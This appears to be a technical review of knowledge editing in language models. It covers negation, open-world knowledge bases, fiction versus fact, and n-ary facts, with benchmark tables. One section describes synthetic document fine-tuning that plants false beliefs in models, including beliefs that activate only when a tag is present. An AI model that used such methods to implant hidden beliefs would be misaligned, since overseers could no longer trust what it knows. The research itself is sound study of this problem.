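The same model should also be tested with the revised procedure in its prompt, because some failures have nothing to do with editing. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 5.4 out of 10 on problems that combine several rules, and 7.7 with the paper's own training method. If a model skips a step such as reopening the shop even when the procedure is in its prompt, a better editing method is unlikely to help.

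## What is not the case (from late 2025)

Instructions for the shop's upgrade may also need to cover what doesn't apply. For example, a test copy with no customers doesn't have to close before the backup. A triple can't express this, because it only records that a relation holds between a subject and an object. Leaving the triple out doesn't express it either, since a missing triple may be false or unknown.

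### False or unknown

In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) use a small knowledge base about Marie Curie to explain two ways to interpret a missing statement. The only citizenship it lists for her is Polish. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the base is false, so she was not an Australian citizen. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, so whether she was an Australian citizen is unknown.

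The closed-world reading is right about Australia, but it wrongly implies that Curie was not a citizen of France or Russia. Under the open-world reading, the answer is never "no". A search for prize winners who are not US citizens would return nobody, because the base might be missing their US citizenship. The closed-world reading suits a company's complete list of employees, but most large public knowledge bases use the open-world one.

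Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Statements Considered Useful*, propose storing important denials explicitly. A denial can rule out one object, as in "Bruce Willis was not born in the U.S.", or every object, as in "Leonardo DiCaprio has never been married":

$$\neg(s,r,o)\qquad\qquad \neg\exists o:(s,r,o)$$

Wikidata supports the second form with a "no-value" entry, which contributors have used to record that Angela Merkel has no children. In August 2021 it had about 135,000 such entries. More than half used two properties, mostly to record that places in Antarctica belong to no country or that artworks are not sequels. Wikidata had no general way to write the first form.

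The number of true negative statements is practically endless, so a database can store only some of them. Arnaout and colleagues look for facts that hold for similar subjects but are missing for the one in question. For example, several physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking won the Nobel Prize, so "Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics" is worth storing. Within such a group, the method treats a missing fact as false, so it can produce an incorrect statement if the data are incomplete.

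### When a new answer rules out the old one

A positive triple can imply a denial if the relation allows only one object. A person has one birthplace, so someone born in France was not born in Italy. For such relations,

$$(s,r,o)\ \text{and}\ o'\neq o\ \Rightarrow\ \neg(s,r,o')$$

An edit that gives a country a new capital normally implies that the old city is no longer the capital. An edit that gives Prince a new sibling doesn't imply that Tyka Nelson is no longer his sibling, because a person can have several. A count can also rule out further answers. If a knowledge base lists five children for someone and gives the number of children as five, no one else is that person's child.

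The two objects also have to be mutually exclusive. Being born in Paris doesn't rule out being born in France. The triple in an edit request contains none of this information, so it has to come from the editor or the model.

### Editing and asking with "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models distinguish a statement from its denial. In one CounterFact record, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They edited the model with either "is English" or "is not English", then had it complete a prompt ending in either "is" or "is not".

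The nine editors tested were MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET, PRUNE, RECT, EMMET, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. All change the weights at a location chosen in advance, as ROME does. Each made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using four datasets. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 gave exactly the object named in the edit (here, "English") after MEMIT's edits.

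| Edit | Prompt | Desired score | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | High | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | Low | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | High | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| "is not English" | "is" | Low | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The most serious results come from editing with "is not" and prompting with "is". CounterFact's new objects are false, so "Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" is true. After MEMIT inserted true denials like this one, the model gave the false answer to the "is" prompt 81.5% of the time. For the other eight editors, the rate was between 75.6% and 86.4%.

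WikiCounterfact is an exception to the claim by Liu and colleagues that every method collapses on every dataset. After affirmative edits with the nine methods, the models answered only 4% to 8% of the dataset's negated prompts with the edited object. These low rates don't show that the models understood the negation, because MEMIT scored 80.3% on the same prompts by the looser measure, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. After an edit from "French" to "English", a prompt containing "is not" should make "French" the more likely of the two, but the model usually preferred the new object.

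Liu and colleagues suspect that the editing methods rely on shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The editing objective rewards the model for producing "English" but includes no cases where it should avoid that word. The edit may therefore link "Darrieux" directly to "English" and make little use of the words between them.

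MEMIT's keys suggest a more specific explanation. As in the edit to Marco Reus's citizenship, the words after the subject don't affect the key, so all four combinations share the same key at "Darrieux". A value that makes "English" likely after "is not" is therefore also retrieved for the plain prompt, and only the later layers could process the two prompts differently.

Putting the negation before the name, as in "It is false that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", would change the key and help test this explanation. Another approach is to train the editor on cases where the edit should not apply. *ALOE* (2026) does this with prompts that have the same subject but a different relation, and computes its key from the full request. Negated prompts could serve as further contrasts.

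### What unedited models do with "not"

Liu and colleagues don't report how the models answered the negated prompts before editing. A model that already ignores "not" would fail some of these tests even if the edit were perfect.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide the closest available baseline in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They asked eight unedited models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 48.0%.

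Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer for 56.7% of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities, and 86.5% of those based on RippleEdits. After an affirmative edit and a negated prompt, MEMIT scored 60% to 87% on three of the datasets, which is within or close to this range. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and scoring differ, but it shows that MEMIT's scores alone are weak evidence against the edits.

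Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer despite negation more often when they are more confident in it. Successful edits could therefore make the problem worse, since they often give the new answer a very high probability. The experiments suggest that negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens other candidates of the same kind, such as Paris instead of Madrid. If the original answer has enough support, the model still gives it. An edit that pushes strongly toward "English" could likewise be too strong for this mechanism, though Yoon and colleagues did not test edited models.

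The evidence points to both a fault in the edits and an existing weakness with negation. After a negated edit, the model makes errors even on plain prompts, which contain no "not", so trouble with negated questions can't explain those errors. The edit must have caused most of them, because an unedited model would seldom name English as Darrieux's mother tongue. The model's weakness with negation may still contribute during the edit. If the later layers process "is not" much like "is", a value that produces "English" after one will also produce it after the other.

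Unedited models also struggle with negation outside odd questions about what isn't a capital. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, added a single "not" to texts that models had to judge as factual or not, which reversed the correct verdict. When the texts were answers to questions, the accuracy of an unedited Llama 3 8B fell from 76.5% to 55.3%, with chance at 50%. One possible cause is that people rarely write down what is false. Chen, Shi and colleagues, in *Say What You Mean!*, give the example "lions don't live in the ocean" and found that models often failed to write valid sentences from such knowledge.

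Seo and colleagues then tried to fix this by inserting negated facts with AlphaEdit. Inserting 1,000 of them slightly improved judgments of negated text but reduced accuracy on the original text in one of the three datasets, and it did not teach the model how to use "not". They left out ROME and MEMIT because both severely damaged performance on the original text.

### Judging the new fact true or false

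Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 completed 98.2% of the edited prompts correctly but scored 64.6% on this true-or-false test. For Qwen2.5, the two scores were 93.4% and 37.3%. The true-or-false score was usually lower than the completion score, but it was higher in four of the 36 comparisons on Qwen2.5.

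The scoring makes the editors look worse because Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but kept those that changed from true to false. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 statements both times, and the edit makes it accept 50 of the other 80. It now accepts 70% of the statements, but its score is 50/80, or 62.5%. But the correct answer is always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would be marked correct on every remaining statement.

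A gap between how a model completes a statement and how it judges one also doesn't have to come from editing. Hase and colleagues found a large mismatch between the two probabilities in their small model before they edited it. This kind of test wasn't new either, since *FAME* (2024), a benchmark of 128,000 facts, already included fact-checking questions.

### Whether the old answer survives

A model can accept a new fact without rejecting the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts by fine-tuning, then continued training with a different answer for each. The models switched to the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check each answer separately, they often accepted both. The training text never stated that the old answer was wrong.

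For some facts, it may be reasonable for the model to accept both the old and the new answer. In one example, an invented drug is "a cure" for an invented disease, and a second cure wouldn't make the first stop working. A stricter test would compare relations that allow one answer with those that allow several. The model should reject the old answer only when the relation allows just one.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied edited models that state the new answer and then contradict it. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, a model might answer "Rome" and then say that the tower is in Paris. On Llama 3.1, this happened in 4.1% to 29.3% of answers to direct questions, depending on the editor. When failures on either a direct question or one that mentioned both answers were counted, the rate reached 47.3% for AdaLoRA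 and nearly 30% for AlphaEdit.

Li and colleagues also forced unedited models to begin with the new answer. Qwen2.5 then contradicted it 95.6% of the time, but only 6.6% of the time when the prompt also contained a story explaining the change, such as an agreement to move the tower. An unedited model should contradict the new answers because they were false, but Li and colleagues take the 95.6% rate as evidence of a basic flaw in replacing isolated facts. The rate does show that a model can firmly reject a claim in its own words even if it handles "is not" prompts badly.

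The old answer can return because the edit may not have erased it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that current editors may only suppress old knowledge. Even complete erasure would not encode that the old answer is false.

### Removing an answer and denying it

Suppose a knowledge base gives Lyon as a woman's birthplace, and a researcher finds that the source is unreliable. The right change is to remove Lyon, since she may still have been born there. If the researcher instead finds proof that she was born elsewhere, the right change is to record that she was not born in Lyon. The table shows how a model with no other information about her should answer in each case.

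| Change | Where was she born? | In Lyon? | In Nice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lyon | Yes | No |
| Remove Lyon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deny Lyon | Unknown, but not Lyon | No | Unknown |
| Replace Lyon with Nice | Nice | No | Yes |

The question "Where was she born?" barely distinguishes removing the claim that she was born in Lyon from replacing it with a denial, so a test has to include the question "Was she born in Lyon?" Measuring the probability of "Lyon" as a completion isn't enough either, because it can be low when the model has no information about her birthplace.

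Deleting a statement from Wikidata rarely means that it is false. Arnaout and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 statements about people that contributors had deleted between January 2017 and January 2018. More than 82% of the deletions reflected changes in wording, detail or database structure. Another 15% of the statements were back a year later, and only 3% of the deletions were real denials. A model trained to reject every deleted statement would therefore reject many true ones.

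Editing methods that remove old knowledge need the same care. *CoME* (2025) combines editing with unlearning to try to remove the outdated fact, so that it doesn't conflict with the new one. After an edit to a person's birthplace, the model should also reject the old answer when asked about it, but a second award leaves the first one true, so removing the old answer would be a mistake.

A store outside the model can record that a fact is false. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) attaches a dated record of truth values to each stored fact. If a new document contradicts "Mary works in a warehouse", a language model can mark the fact as false or rewrite it as something true. If the document only reports that Mary went for a jog, the fact stays as it is.

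## Facts true in a story, a viewpoint or a hypothesis (2024 to 2026)

Marking a claim as false doesn't always settle what a model should do with it. The claim may be true in a novel, or someone may believe it, and users may ask about the novel or the person. Mark Twain was born in Missouri, but consider three sentences:

1. Mark Twain was born in London.
2. In a certain novel, Mark Twain was born in London.
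3. Anna believes that Mark Twain was born in London.

All three sentences contain the triple (Mark Twain, born in, London), but only the first asserts it. The second and third can be true while the first is false, because a novelist can put Twain's birth anywhere and Anna can be wrong.

### What follows from each sentence

The truth of a belief report can depend on which name it uses. Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, so if Twain had been born in London, Clemens would have been too. But if Anna has never heard the name Samuel Clemens, "Anna believes that Mark Twain was born in London" can be true while "Anna believes that Samuel Clemens was born in London" seems false. Some philosophers argue that the second report is true but misleading. RippleEdits tests whether an edit holds under all of the subject's names, which would be the wrong test for an edit about what Anna believes.

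The table shows how a model should answer after accepting each sentence as true, if it knows nothing else about Anna or the novel.

| Question | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Mark Twain born? | London | Missouri | Missouri |
| Where was Samuel Clemens born? | London | Missouri | Missouri |
| Where was Twain born in the novel? | London, unless the novel differs | London | Missouri, unless the novel differs |
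| Where does Anna think Twain was born? | Unknown | Unknown | London |
| Where does Anna think Clemens was born? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Readers usually assume that real facts also hold in a story unless the story contradicts them, but they should not assume that facts in the story hold in the real world. Similarly, the hypothesis "Suppose Twain had been born in London" supports conclusions about his nationality that hold only within the hypothesis.

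A database can record the speaker or the novel as a qualifier on a triple, but it must then prevent software from dropping the qualifier. In *Shrinking Embeddings for Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs*, Xiong, Nayyeri and colleagues (2023) assume that a true statement stays true without its qualifiers. For example, if the statement that Einstein studied at ETH Zurich has his degree as a qualifier, removing the degree leaves it true. They exclude statements such as "Crimea belongs to Russia, said by Putin", which doesn't imply that Crimea belongs to Russia.

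CounterFact does not distinguish facts true in a story or hypothesis from facts about the real world. Its false statements are added to the model as plain facts, and a successful edit changes the answer to an ordinary question. If the statement came from a novel, that change would be an error, because the fiction would be affecting answers about the real world. Some in-context editing prompts do introduce a supposition, such as "Imagine that" in RippleEdits, but researchers still score the answers as if the supposition were real. One baseline in *Cortex* (2026) has the model speak as an observer from a "parallel timeline" and treat the edits as unquestionable reality.

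### Whether unedited models keep stories and facts apart

To keep a story separate from the world, a model first needs stable answers about the world. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, tested nine models for this with 885 statements, which included facts, conspiracy theories, misconceptions, stereotypes and fiction. They asked about each statement in five ways, roughly as follows:

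- Is this true?
- Is this true in the real world?
- As someone who prefers well-reasoned arguments, do you think this is true?
- I believe this is true. Am I right?
- I believe this is false. Am I right?

A stable model should give the same answer to the first four questions and the opposite answer to the last. Khatun and Brown read the responses themselves because automatic methods misjudged them, and they report general trends instead of scores. No model was perfectly consistent. The small model zephyr-7b-alpha did best, followed by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user. For example, it told one user that affirmative action in schools is necessary and another that it isn't.

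Khatun and Brown then had four of the models write short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories based on fictional statements all presented them as discoveries. For example, unicorns don't exist until someone finds one deep in a forest. None of the stories took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary. The researchers see this as a sign that the models lack a worldview they can alter, but a discovery also makes an easy plot for a short story. They didn't ask the models what was true in a story and then in reality, so the study doesn't directly test whether models confuse the two.

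Models may recognize fiction and still answer questions as if it were true. *Shared Imagination* (2024) found that models often identified a paragraph about an invented concept as fictional when asked directly. When they answered multiple-choice questions about the same kind of paragraph, they were much less likely to choose the option that the concept doesn't exist.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested whether fictional statements disturb a model's answers about real ones. They asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. Others used made-up names, such as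 the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. If $B_0$ is the set of true statements that a model accepts without a list and $B_1$ the set it accepts with one, the share it gives up is

$$\rho=\frac{|B_0\setminus B_1|}{|B_0|}$$

These are the median shares across the models:

| Statements in the list | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made up, with letter patterns from real statements | 51% | 49% |
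| Made up, with letter patterns from fiction | 53% | 67% |
| From known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From known fiction and true within it | 17% | 29% |

After being given such a list, the typical model stopped labelling about half the true city statements as true, although nothing about Norminsk is evidence against Surat being in India. Familiar fiction had less effect, perhaps because the models had already learned it as fiction. These figures also count statements that a model came to label neither true nor false, so they may show growing doubt about the whole list of cities instead of belief in a false location.

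Dies and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize true statements from the models' hidden states. When they trained the probes with fictional or made-up statements labeled as true, fewer than 8% of the factually true statements lost their classification as true. The hidden states came from each statement without the list in front of it, so this result doesn't show that a model keeps its beliefs internally while its answers change.

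### Edits that should hold in every context

An edit should hold whatever text comes before the question. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called CHED, which adds a sentence before the prompts of 21,782 CounterFact edits. The sentence contains the subject, the old object, the new object, or a word that Wikidata links to one of them. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new object and leave out the old one.

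These are the results for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in percent. The examples are for an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. CoRE is the editor Park and colleagues propose.

| The added sentence contains | Example | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence added | | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| The new object | Soccer | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| A word linked to the new object | Football | 88.0 | 93.2 |
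| The subject | Michael Jordan | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| A word linked to the subject | Magic Johnson | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| A word linked to the old object | FIBA | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| The old object | Basketball | 46.4 | 55.4 |

The 46.4% probably overstates how often MEMIT's edits fail. The sentence "He started playing basketball in high school" is some evidence for the old answer. Also, a model that continued "soccer, although he once played basketball" would count as wrong. The sentence about FIBA, basketball's governing body, is a fairer test because it doesn't mention Jordan's sport, and MEMIT still lost 18 points with it.

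In a separate test that checked only the first ten tokens, MEMIT scored 86.5% after sentences with a word linked to the old object, and 73.9% when the same sentences came as a user message. Replacing the linked word with a random one raised the second score to 85.2%, so the drop came mainly from the linked word rather than the extra sentence.

When it searches for the value of an edit, CoRE replaces the unrelated texts that MEMIT places before the prompt with ones containing the subject and the old and new objects. It also adds a penalty that, apart from scaling, is

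$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the $i$th text. The penalty is zero when the state is the same whatever came before. This helps a correction but would work against an edit about a novel. If one text began "In the novel" and another "In real life", the penalty would push the model toward the same state after both.

*SUIT* (2025) reports higher CHED scores, averaging 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for its own editor. When the prompt follows sentences containing the old object, it reports 73.6% for MEMIT, while Park and colleagues found 46.4%, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

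Edited models can also revert to the original fact without a distracting sentence. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a model edited to say that Japan's official language is Swedish was asked for the official language of the country of *Naruto*'s author. Its reasoning began with Swedish, then raised the possibility that this was fictional and returned to Japanese. The edit failed as a correction, but an edit about a story would need this distinction between fiction and fact. Other edited models misapply the distinction. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) found that edited models called a real person or thing fictional in 16% of samples. One described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by someone else.

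### Edits that should hold in only one context

The main risk of teaching a model a fact from a novel is that it will also state that fact in ordinary answers. The closest evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. They then tested whether labeling the documents as false would stop the model from treating the claims as true.

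| Label during training | Effect on ordinary answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| A warning that the document is false | Less belief in absurd claims, little change for plausible ones |
| A warning that also identifies the false parts | About the same |
| An instruction to pretend, placed before a document | No belief in absurd claims, less belief in some tests of the others |
| An instruction to pretend, placed before a chat | No belief in any type of claim |

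One of the absurd claims was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When asked directly, the model identified the labeled documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers. Labeling a book as a novel on its title page might therefore do little to stop a model from treating a plausible claim in it as true.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the training toward a role-playing part of the model and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction before each chat listed the false facts, so the model could copy them from the prompt without storing them. But copying can't fully explain the results, because the more detailed warning also summarized the false claims and didn't prevent belief in the plausible ones.

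Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to believe a false fact only when it appeared in a tag at the start of the prompt. They trained the model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the tag. With 10,000 training facts, it treated new tagged facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training.

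The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, affected whether the model treated the facts as true only when the tag was present. Three rates produced equally strong belief with the tag, but the two higher rates also produced belief without it. A test that used only tagged prompts would not have detected this difference.

False facts can also affect more generally what a model treats as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked a model whether each of 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the mineral "orrenite", was real or fictional. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to "real".

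| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After training on one false fact, no tag | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| After training on many tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The training documents did not need to mention orrenite for the model to become more willing to accept it. The tag limited this effect but may not have prevented it. The uncertainty ranges for the first and third rows overlap, so the smaller decline could be due to chance.

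The tagged model still doesn't model fiction, because Sutradhar and Roger wanted it to assert the tagged fact without mentioning its source. An answer to a reader's question about a novel should distinguish fiction from reality, such as "in the novel, London".

An edit can also depend on its context by accident. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited with a passage of text may recall its facts only when the earlier part of the passage is in the prompt. The paper's remedy is to train the model to make the same predictions from a short query as from the full passage. If the passage comes from a novel, the model should recall its facts only when the question is about the novel, but it shouldn't need the passage's exact words to do so.

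No published test seems to have used ROME or MEMIT to insert a claim marked as fiction, a supposition or one person's belief. ROME's equations suggest that such edits would leak into answers about the real world. The phrase "In the novel" before Twain's name could shift the key a little, though averaging over random opening texts reduces the effect. An attribution after the name, such as "according to Anna", can't affect the key. PRISM Edit's approach to dates might help, with one term of its objective requiring "London" for questions about the novel and another requiring "Missouri" for questions about the real Twain.

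The questions about Twain, Clemens and Anna could form the core of a test. It should also include a question about whether the Twain in the novel wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. The answer is yes unless the novel contradicts this, and a model would get it wrong if the editor had cut the story off from all the model's information about the real Twain.

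## Facts with more than two participants (2026)

In "Anna believes that Mark Twain was born in London", Anna is a third participant in the fact, alongside Twain and London. Many ordinary facts also have three or more participants. The fact that Benedict Cumberbatch played Alan Turing in *The Imitation Game* involves an actor, a character and a film. Researchers call a fact n-ary when it joins more than two participants or values. A triple has room for only two, and an editor designed for n-ary facts appeared only in 2026. It stores the facts outside the language model.

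### Two ways to write a degree

Einstein studied physics at the University of Zurich and received a PhD. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Link Prediction in N-ary Knowledge Graphs*, use this fact to compare notations, including these two:

| Notation | Einstein's degree |
|---|---|
| N-ary fact | {person: Einstein, institution: University of Zurich, degree: PhD, major: physics} |
| Triple with qualifiers | (Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich), with {major: physics, degree: PhD} |

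An n-ary fact gives every part a role and treats all parts alike. The other notation, which Wikidata uses, has one main link and attaches the remaining parts to it. This requires a clear subject and object, which some facts lack. Wen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *On the Representation and Embedding of Knowledge Bases Beyond Binary Relations*, give the example of Kobe and Vanessa Bryant's marriage in Dana Point, in which both people have the role of spouse.

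Plain triples are still convenient when information is missing. Weikum and colleagues explain that if only someone's birthplace is known, a database can store that one triple, while a larger record of the birth would have empty fields.

N-ary facts, those with more than two participants, are common. Wen and colleagues (2016) found that more than a third of the entities in Freebase, a large public knowledge base, took part in at least one. *A Dataset for Hyper-Relational Extraction and a Cube-Filling Approach* (Chia, 2022) cites the same finding as 30%. This is a share of entities, so it doesn't show what share of facts are n-ary. *Knowledge Hypergraphs* (Fatemi, Taslakian and colleagues, 2019) reports that 61% of Freebase's relations have more than two participants. That is a share of relation types, although the survey by Wei and colleagues gives it as a share of facts.

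Chia also matched Wikidata facts with sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia articles and sorted the common qualifiers by type. About 48% concerned time, 19% quantity, 12% role, 11% parts of a whole and 9% location. A quantity might be the number of matches a soccer player has played for Poland, and a role might be John Sculley's position as chief executive of Apple. Benchmarks for dated facts therefore cover only about half of these qualifiers.

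### Two degrees, eight combinations

Suppose Ruth Keller, an invented historian, has a bachelor's degree in law from Leeds and a doctorate in history from Oslo. A database might store her universities, levels and fields as separate triples:

- (Ruth Keller, university, Leeds) and (Ruth Keller, university, Oslo)
- (Ruth Keller, level, bachelor's) and (Ruth Keller, level, doctorate)
- (Ruth Keller, field, law) and (Ruth Keller, field, history)

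All six triples are true, but they don't show which values belong together. Picking one value from each line gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible degrees, only two of which are real. With three degrees, there would be 27 combinations, three of them real. Even if we know that Keller has exactly two degrees and that each value belongs to one of them, Leeds could go with either level and either field, which leaves four possible pairs of degrees.

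Linking the values to each other only partly helps. The star-to-clique conversion replaces each fact with links between every pair of its participants. If Keller were the only person in the database, links from Leeds to "bachelor's" and "law" would restore the right grouping. But if another student earned a doctorate in history from Leeds, that record would link Leeds to "doctorate" and "history", and the links would also fit a Leeds doctorate in history for Keller.

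Fatemi and colleagues give a similar example with flights, in which Air Canada, New York and Los Angeles are all linked to each other although Air Canada doesn't fly between the two cities. Wen and colleagues point out that the conversion can't be reversed, and found that FB15K, then a popular dataset for predicting missing facts, had already lost information this way.

### When triples preserve the grouping

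Lien, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRAG*, claim that no scheme can turn facts with more than two participants into links between the existing entities while keeping the original facts recoverable, each participant's role intact, and separate events separate. They support this with an example instead of a full proof. If Alice gives Bob a book and Carol a pen, linking Alice to each recipient and each gift produces the same links as if Bob got the pen and Carol the book. But the example rules out only that scheme, because links between recipients and gifts would distinguish the two cases.

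A counting argument gives the general claim better support. Take one type of fact with three participants, a database with $N$ entities, and a scheme that uses $R$ fixed relations. There are $N^3$ possible facts but only $RN^2$ possible triples. Since a database can contain any selection of facts,

$$2^{N^3}>2^{RN^2}\quad\text{when } N>R$$

There are then more possible databases than sets of triples, so at least two different databases must produce the same triples. The argument doesn't apply if the scheme allows new relations. For example, (Ruth Keller, received a bachelor's in law from, Leeds) preserves the grouping by putting two of the values in the relation.

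Another solution is to add a node for the degree itself:

- (degree 1, holder, Ruth Keller)
- (degree 1, university, Leeds)
- (degree 1, level, bachelor's)
- (degree 1, field, law)

This is called reification, and Fatemi and colleagues note that it loses no information. A fact with $k$ participants becomes $k$ triples and one new node, so Keller's two degrees take eight triples. Freebase stored n-ary facts this way. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes how the YAGO2 project instead added a time and a location to the triple, giving it five places. That format would have no place for the level or field of a degree.

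Triples can therefore represent n-ary facts, but an editor now has to keep a group of triples consistent. Correcting the field of Keller's law degree changes only one triple. Replacing the whole degree changes several, and an incomplete edit leaves a false description that mixes details of the old and new degrees.

The added node also has no ordinary name. Fatemi and colleagues found that such nodes cause problems for programs that predict missing facts, because a node added at test time has no learned vector. On one dataset, a method that used these nodes ranked the right answer first 7% of the time, compared with 41% for their own method, which works on whole facts. ROME would have a related problem, because it computes its key from the subject's words and no text mentions "degree 1".

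### Adding and dropping qualifiers

Xiong and colleagues use the name qualifier monotonicity for their assumption that dropping qualifiers keeps a true statement true. It also applies to questions. Asked where Einstein was educated, a database returns the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. If the question specifies a bachelor's degree, only ETH Zurich remains. In general, if $A(Q)$ is the set of answers to a question with qualifiers $Q$, then

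$$Q_1\subseteq Q_2\ \Rightarrow\ A(Q_2)\subseteq A(Q_1)$$

Adding a qualifier to a question can remove answers but never add any, which provides a way to check an edit. Suppose Keller's bachelor's degree in law turns out to be from York, not Leeds. An edited model should answer York when asked where she earned that degree, and should include York among its answers when asked where she studied. If York appears only when the question mentions the bachelor's degree, the model's answers are inconsistent.

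The rule fails for beliefs and reported claims, such as Anna's belief about Twain. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) classifies the 300 most important qualifiers by how often and in how many different ways contributors use them. It highlights those that express uncertainty and those that limit a statement to a time, place or organization. Limiting qualifiers follow the rule only if the triple without them is read loosely. "John Tory was mayor of Toronto until 2023" implies that he was mayor at some time, but not that he is mayor now.

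### An editor that stores whole facts

Chan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperPatch*, built an editor around n-ary facts. The editor stores each fact in a hypergraph, as a sentence linked to all of its participants.

The paper uses "structural drift" in two ways. In the formal problem statement, it means a growing mismatch between the edited store and the search component, which learned from an earlier version of that store. In the abstract, it means the damage done by splitting n-ary facts into triples. The mismatch could affect a store in any format, so evidence of one problem isn't evidence of the other. The paper's definition of an n-ary fact also says that splitting the fact into binary facts loses its meaning, which overlooks the event nodes that preserve it.

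When a new fact arrives, HyperPatch finds similar stored sentences and compares their phrases.

| Difference from the stored fact | Action |
|---|---|
| One phrase, outside the subject | Replace the stored fact |
| The subject, or two phrases | Add the new fact and keep the old one |
| More than two phrases | Ignore the edit |

Under these rules, if Keller took another bachelor's degree at Leeds, in economics, HyperPatch would wrongly replace her law degree, because the new sentence would differ from the stored one only in its field. If a correction changed both the university and the field, HyperPatch could keep the wrong degree alongside the right one.

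After each update, HyperPatch uses a small neural network to adjust the vectors for searching the store. To answer a question, HyperPatch has a language model split it into steps, then retrieves facts for each step and puts them in the prompt. The weights of the language model that answers don't change.

Chan and colleagues tested it on two parts of MQuAKE, one with 3,000 cases based on false edits and one with 1,868 based on real changes. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 got every step right after all the edits.

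| Editor | Location of the edits | False edits | Real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| ROME | Weights | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| MEMIT | Weights | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MeLLo | Stored sentences | 36.0 | 65.5 |
| PokeMQA | Stored sentences | 36.4 | 67.8 |
| KeDKG | Stored triples | 35.6 | 77.3 |
| HyperPatch | Stored n-ary facts | 71.4 | 93.6 |

The paper's headline figures of 96.24% and 21.06% are relative gains over the next-best editor, not accuracies. The absolute leads are 35 and 16 percentage points, which are still large.

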